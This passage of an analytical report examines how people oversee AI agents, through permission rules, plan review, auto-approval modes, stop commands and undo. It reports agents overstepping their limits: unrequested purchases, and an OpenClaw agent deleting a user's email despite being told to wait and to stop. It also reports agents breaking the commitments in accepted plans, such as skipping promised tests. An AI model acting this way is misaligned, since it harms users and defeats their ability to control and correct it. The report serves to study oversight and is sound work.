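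The judgement was also easier. Yan's overreach actions were unrequested but not necessarily dangerous, so participants could compare each one with the task they had just read. People need to know what could go wrong to recognise a dangerous command, but they don't need technical knowledge to notice that they never asked for a $25 lounge pass.

Overreach was also frequent, and participants had good reason to expect it. Five of the eight questions before the task described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional pass, deleting an old record or reading private messages. These matched six of the seven overreach actions. No question matched the seventh, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the per-action group approved it. The call was also the most harmless of the seven, so the missing question may not be why they approved it. Excluding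 the call, the group's blocking rate would have been about 68%.

The sessions were short, averaging about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, so approval fatigue had little time to develop. This probably matters least, because Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Yan's participants refused about 6% of the required actions and were roughly ten times as likely to refuse overreach. The estimated ratio for Anthropic's testers was 4.5, so Yan's participants were not simply quicker to refuse everything. Neither blocking rate is a general measure of human oversight. People would probably supervise a consumer agent that seldom overreaches less carefully than they did Yan's, and they might supervise a coding agent with clearer prompts better than they did Anthropic's.

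### What a standing rule covers

Yan assigned each action to a category by hand, so every rule worked as intended. In real use, software has to decide which rule applies. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In a test on 120 tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. The program also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a risky one.

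A rule can also stay in force after the facts that justified it have changed. Suppose a developer permanently allows an agent to run a script that publishes a website. The script reads other files, and a change to any of them can change what the script does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined the history of 20 public code projects and found 542 saved changes to files that an approved run would read. Checking only the approved file would have missed 296 of them (55%).

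The remedy is to tie the approval to the contents of every file the run reads, so that a change to any of them cancels the approval. The user would then have to approve again after about one saved change in ten, which seems a modest burden. But the list of files should not come from the agent. When coding agents drew up the list for one project, 16 runs produced five different lists.

Since users can't foresee everything, they need to be able to change their minds. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions such as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which in mid-2026 offered no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old one restored it.

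### Plans that look right

A plan avoids some of these problems because it concerns a single task and the user can read it just before the work begins. But reading a plan helps only if the user can tell a good one from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed.

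The experiment varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether the assistant carried it out automatically or let them check and correct each action. It covered all four combinations. After reading each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result.

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often, about 87% of the time. Editing didn't help people judge the plans better; with or without it, their trust matched a plan's quality in about half of all cases, which is what someone would achieve by trusting every plan. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

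Some flaws were hard to see. In one task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The step looked fine, but the program turned each step into only one action, so the second transaction never took place. The tutorial had explained this restriction, but a user of a real assistant might never hear of it.

User involvement had mixed effects on the results. The table shows how often the assistant completed the task correctly:

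| | Automatic execution | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's plan | 54% | 53% |
| Plan the user could edit | 47% | 56% |

None of these differences was reliable overall. With editing, 10–13% of the currency transactions were correct, compared with none without it, but editing made results worse when the original plan was good. In an alarm-setting task, the assistant succeeded in 89–95% of cases with its own plan and 75–82% when users could edit it. Being involved also made people less confident and increased their mental workload.

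Even when the plan had the highest rating, the assistant failed about a third of the time, often because it filled in a wrong detail. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so today's agents should fail much less often. There is less reason to expect people's trust to be better placed now, since newer models also write more convincing plans.

### How closely developers read plans

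Companies report that people approve most plans. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, built a coding agent called HULA that drafts a plan for an engineer to refine before it writes any code. The developers' paper, *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024), describes the system, and Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests from it. Engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, according to *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026). Claude Code's users approve fewer, rejecting 39%. These rates don't measure how carefully anyone read the plans, and the two tools may handle very different work.

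Interviews suggest that many people review plans quickly. Of ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues, six described skimming or otherwise rushing plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to inspect the code afterwards or knew they could undo the change, which are sensible reasons to hurry. But hurrying sometimes caused problems. One practitioner estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

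Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct this limited attention to the parts that matter. A Waypoint plan lists the agent's assumptions and its evidence for each. It also lists the sources the agent couldn't reach, the alternatives it rejected, and tests that will show whether each stage is complete. Waypoint hides technical details unless the user opens them. Users can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a test, then return the plan for revision. The agent starts work only after the user clicks "Accept plan".

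Sixteen participants, mostly professional developers, each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex:

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
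| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

People using Waypoint asked for more substantive changes and felt more in control, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. So they were more willing to let the agent go ahead without measurably understanding more. The quiz had only three questions per task, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. Unlike the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, these developers worked only with plans that current models had written for them, so the study can't show whether Waypoint helps people reject a bad plan.

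### When a plan binds the agent

Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what happened in between. This saves a lot of work if agents follow their plans.

Agents often don't follow the plans they are given. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent, using four models smaller or older than today's best. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. In others, the researchers removed the plan, changed its steps or repeated it at intervals. Nothing enforced these plans, and the models followed them to different degrees. Some skipped reproducing the bug, and one kept reproducing it before the fix even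 when the plan put the fix first.

Liu and colleagues measure compliance with three scores between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned kinds of step that the agent took, and order is the share that it took in the planned sequence. Focus is the number of planned kinds divided by the number either planned or taken, so it falls when the agent adds a new kind. Suppose the meeting agent has a four-step plan, skips checking whether the guests are free, and books a room that wasn't in the plan. Coverage and order are both 3/4, focus is 4/5, and compliance is about 0.77. But if the agent took all four steps in order, it would score a perfect 1 even if it did something the user never agreed to during one of them, such as messaging the whole department.

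Advisory plans are still useful. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and repeating it every five steps improved their results. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

To examine compliance in more detail, Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision after the study, then checked whether they kept 51 specific commitments that participants had added. Agents kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. Most of the broken commitments were tests or checks that the agents never ran. Waypoint also told agents to record evidence for each test as they worked, so those instructions may have contributed as much to its better results as the plan itself.

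Ordinary testing would have missed these failures. All 32 versions passed every test of the requested features, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One of the 32 passed despite lacking the web and mobile changes in its plan. Waypoint's records make such gaps easier to find but don't prevent them. In one case, the agent used a method that the accepted Waypoint plan had explicitly ruled out.

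A plan binds an agent only where a program enforces it. Plan modes can reliably prevent the agent from changing anything in the project until the user accepts the plan. After that, the plan is usually just more text for the model to read. To make the meeting plan binding, a program could, for this task, block messages to any address except the four guests' and limit calendar changes to the one event. It couldn't do this for a step such as "sort out any problems with the room", because that wording doesn't specify which actions to block.

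The currency task showed a drawback of binding plans. The program enforced the plan's structure, one action per step, and participants could not add the missing step once the work had begun. Users therefore need a way to reopen a binding plan. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If the usual room were taken, the meeting agent would have to get a revised plan approved before cancelling a colleague's booking.

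## Supervising an agent while it runs

Because plans and rules can't cover everything an agent will run into, many users instead watch for problems while it works. Under control by exception, the user starts a task, lets the agent run without approving each step, and interrupts only if something goes wrong. This protects the user only if they notice the problem in time, can stop the agent, and can undo whatever it did before stopping.

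Users often have little time to react. If an agent takes one action every five seconds and its user needs a minute to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent will take another 12 actions first. At that pace, the meeting agent would finish all eight of its actions in 40 seconds, before its user could stop it.

One advantage of watching an agent over deciding everything beforehand is that people sometimes discover what they want only when they see it doing something else. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked for toothpaste often didn't think to name a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. They also stepped in when the agent was repeating steps without making progress, and sometimes took over before a step they couldn't reverse. However, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that detailed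 supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds, so agents also need rules for when to pause and ask.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

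Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which experienced users stop checking routine steps and have better instincts about when to step in. But the same figures could reflect complacency. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Once they turn prompts off, they can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if they were paying less attention.

A rough calculation shows how little the published rates settle. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and full auto-approval covers exactly 20% of new users' sessions and 40% of experienced users'. The interruption rate in auto-approved sessions then depends on the rate in all other sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report. If that rate is the same for both groups, the possibilities include:

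| Turns interrupted in other sessions | Implied rate in auto-approved sessions, new users | Implied rate, experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 1% | 21% | 21% |
| 3% | 13% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 15% |

At 1%, the shift towards auto-approval explains the whole rise in interruptions, without any change in how watchful users are. Experienced users interrupt auto-approved work slightly less often than new users if the figure is below 1%, and more often if it is above.

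Anthropic acknowledges other explanations, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the start from those who gave up earlier. And many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

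To tell whether experience improves supervision or makes users complacent, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, on similar tasks, and report interruptions separately for each permission mode. Better still, they could plant harmless mistakes in auto-approved runs, much as Anthropic later planted dangerous commands among permission prompts. If supervision improves, experienced users should stop a larger share of these mistakes, before the agent has taken as many further actions, and with fewer needless interruptions, whereas complacent users should stop fewer mistakes or stop them later.

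Interviews suggest that complacency is at least part of the explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues spoke to 12 regular users of AI before running their programming experiment. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked, and another stopped checking once the system seemed to be "doing a good job". Some deliberately stopped monitoring unimportant tasks, which is reasonable, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. An obvious failure, such as a citation to a nonexistent article, prompted one user to start checking again. In the experiment, participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed. Visible failures are a poor basis for supervising the meeting agent, because a message sent to the wrong department looks just like one sent successfully.

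The time available to supervise a turn also varies widely. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would usually miss all of it. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. That standard is sensible, but we can't tell whether anyone meets it by counting interruptions.

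### Loosened permissions and a new default

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had turned off much of the approval system themselves. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

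Most of these rules allowed far more than they seemed to. About 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so allowing all Python commands is almost the same as allowing everything, though a user might reasonably think they had approved only one tool.

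Anthropic announced on August 7 that auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, would become the default in Claude Code. The change applied to new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and developers using the API still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On October 22, the company said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

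Making auto mode the default takes away a chance to refuse from users who read every prompt carefully, but it adds a check for those who had allowed all Python commands, because auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Many users had such rules, so the new default probably tightened control for a large group, even though it removed their prompts.

The classifier also wrongly allows some actions. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be different. When the classifier does miss something, the user is still the last safeguard, but now has fewer prompts to draw their attention to it.

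### How practitioners watch their agents

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits appeared in a larger group. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose several ways of overseeing an agent:

| Way of overseeing the agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it during the work | 69.2% |
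| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

At least ten people said both that they interrupt agents and that they let them run with little monitoring, presumably on different tasks. About 70% said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they step back once an agent has proved reliable.

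Respondents' limits included folders the agent couldn't touch and commands it couldn't run. Some said they would never grant certain kinds of access, with 61.7% ruling out sensitive data and 56.1% ruling out administrator rights. When reviewing work, 73.9% read the changes themselves, 67.0% looked at the agent's reasoning or logs, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. But 42.1% said they sometimes skimp on reading the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or have too much of it to read.

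These habits make past approvals hard to interpret. Someone who has clicked "allow" on 50 similar requests may trust the agent, or may have a deadline and be tired of clicking. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns permissions from repeated approvals, since it could turn choices made out of fatigue into lasting rules. Asking the user to confirm each learned rule would help, though a tired user might click through that question too.

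Trust explains some approvals, since 57.0% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. But one interviewee who trusted the tool added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages show the range of habits better than they show how common each one is.

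### The inbox that an agent wouldn't stop deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison preserved her account and a description of her screenshots.

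At 6:00 PM the Meta AI director asked the agent what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

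Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and clearly told the agent to stop, but the software did not recognise her messages as stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change its developers made soon afterwards, shows that the earlier code treated only six words as stop commands when sent alone: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. There was also a "/stop" command. Yue's messages, including "STOP OPENCLAW", matched none of these, though "stop" alone would apparently have worked.

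The new code added her last two phrases, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "do not do that" as another addition (OpenClaw, 2026). A message still has to match a listed phrase exactly. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the documented list, and "wait", which used to work, is no longer there. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, other messages sent during a run guide the agent only when the program next calls the model. If the agent has started one command that loops through a whole inbox, an ordinary message may not reach it until the loop has finished.

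Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. According to the same page, users end background processes by asking the agent to do it, so they depend on the agent even when it is the problem. A clearly visible stop button that is handled by a program outside the model and also ends background work would be much safer than a list of phrases to remember under stress.

Some retellings exaggerated the damage. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a trade fair speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The command in Yue's screenshot moved messages older than February 15 to the trash unless they were on a list of mail to keep, so she may well have been able to recover them.

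### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue blamed the original deletion on compaction, in which a program replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to keep it within the model's text limit. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent later wrote that it had violated the instruction, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. Yue's explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for why the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox.

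That test on a small inbox had gone well for weeks and earned her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She later called relying on it a "rookie mistake". She had good reason to trust the agent with a small inbox, but the test was little evidence of how it would handle a large one, where it would work under different conditions.

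A model may forget, misread or disregard an instruction, whereas a program applies an enforced limit whatever the model does. OpenClaw's security documentation describes guardrails in the system prompt (the general instructions given to the model) as "soft guidance only" and explains that hard enforcement comes from controls such as tool permissions and approvals. By default, though, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without approval prompts, and users have to turn on sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine.

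| Way of protecting the inbox | Survives compaction? | What would still let the agent delete mail |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the chat | Not reliably | The model loses or ignores it |
| Rule in a permanent memory file | Yes | The model ignores it |
| Approval prompt before each deletion | Yes | The user approves |
| Email access without permission to delete | Yes | Another route to the account, such as a logged-in browser |

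After the incident, the agent said it would save Yue's request as a permanent rule. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the agent's memory file survives compaction. Saving the rule there would keep the agent from forgetting it, but the rule would still be an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. Read-only access to the inbox would have been a better choice for a job that only needed suggestions.

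Auto mode lies between these two kinds of protection. A program enforces the classifier's decisions, but the classifier is a model that can misjudge an action. Anthropic has therefore designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems, even if the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

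### What a user can undo after stopping

Even a stop that works perfectly does not undo the agent's earlier actions. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A private draft with a version history meets all three. If the meeting agent cancels a colleague's room booking, the log may show what the booking was, but the user probably can't restore it alone. Guests who have read about the new date will still know about it after the meeting is moved back.

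Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls through its public API were irreversible. The risk is small for any single call but grows over a long task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions make many changes easy to reverse. Of the tools Waghmare and Sufi rated, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those fell into the least reversible class. These draft ratings don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that undo will protect people less as agents move into other kinds of work.

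Undoing one change can also erase another. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone had edited after the agent, the later edits were lost. Merging the versions kept edits to separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may also repeat actions that have already taken effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes recovery systems that record such actions to prevent this. Without such a record, a meeting agent restarted after sending its second message could send both again.

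Few systems can repair the consequences of an agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments. Most of the systems didn't record which actions had depended on a piece of bad information, so a user who found the error would have no list of what to repair.

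A designer could have the agent pause only before actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of this policy to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of requests, though it might still help designers decide which ones deserve the most attention.

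A hold on outgoing mail helps only if it lasts longer than the user takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. Yue was watching, but she still hadn't stopped the agent more than three minutes after her first question, so a one-minute hold would have been too short.
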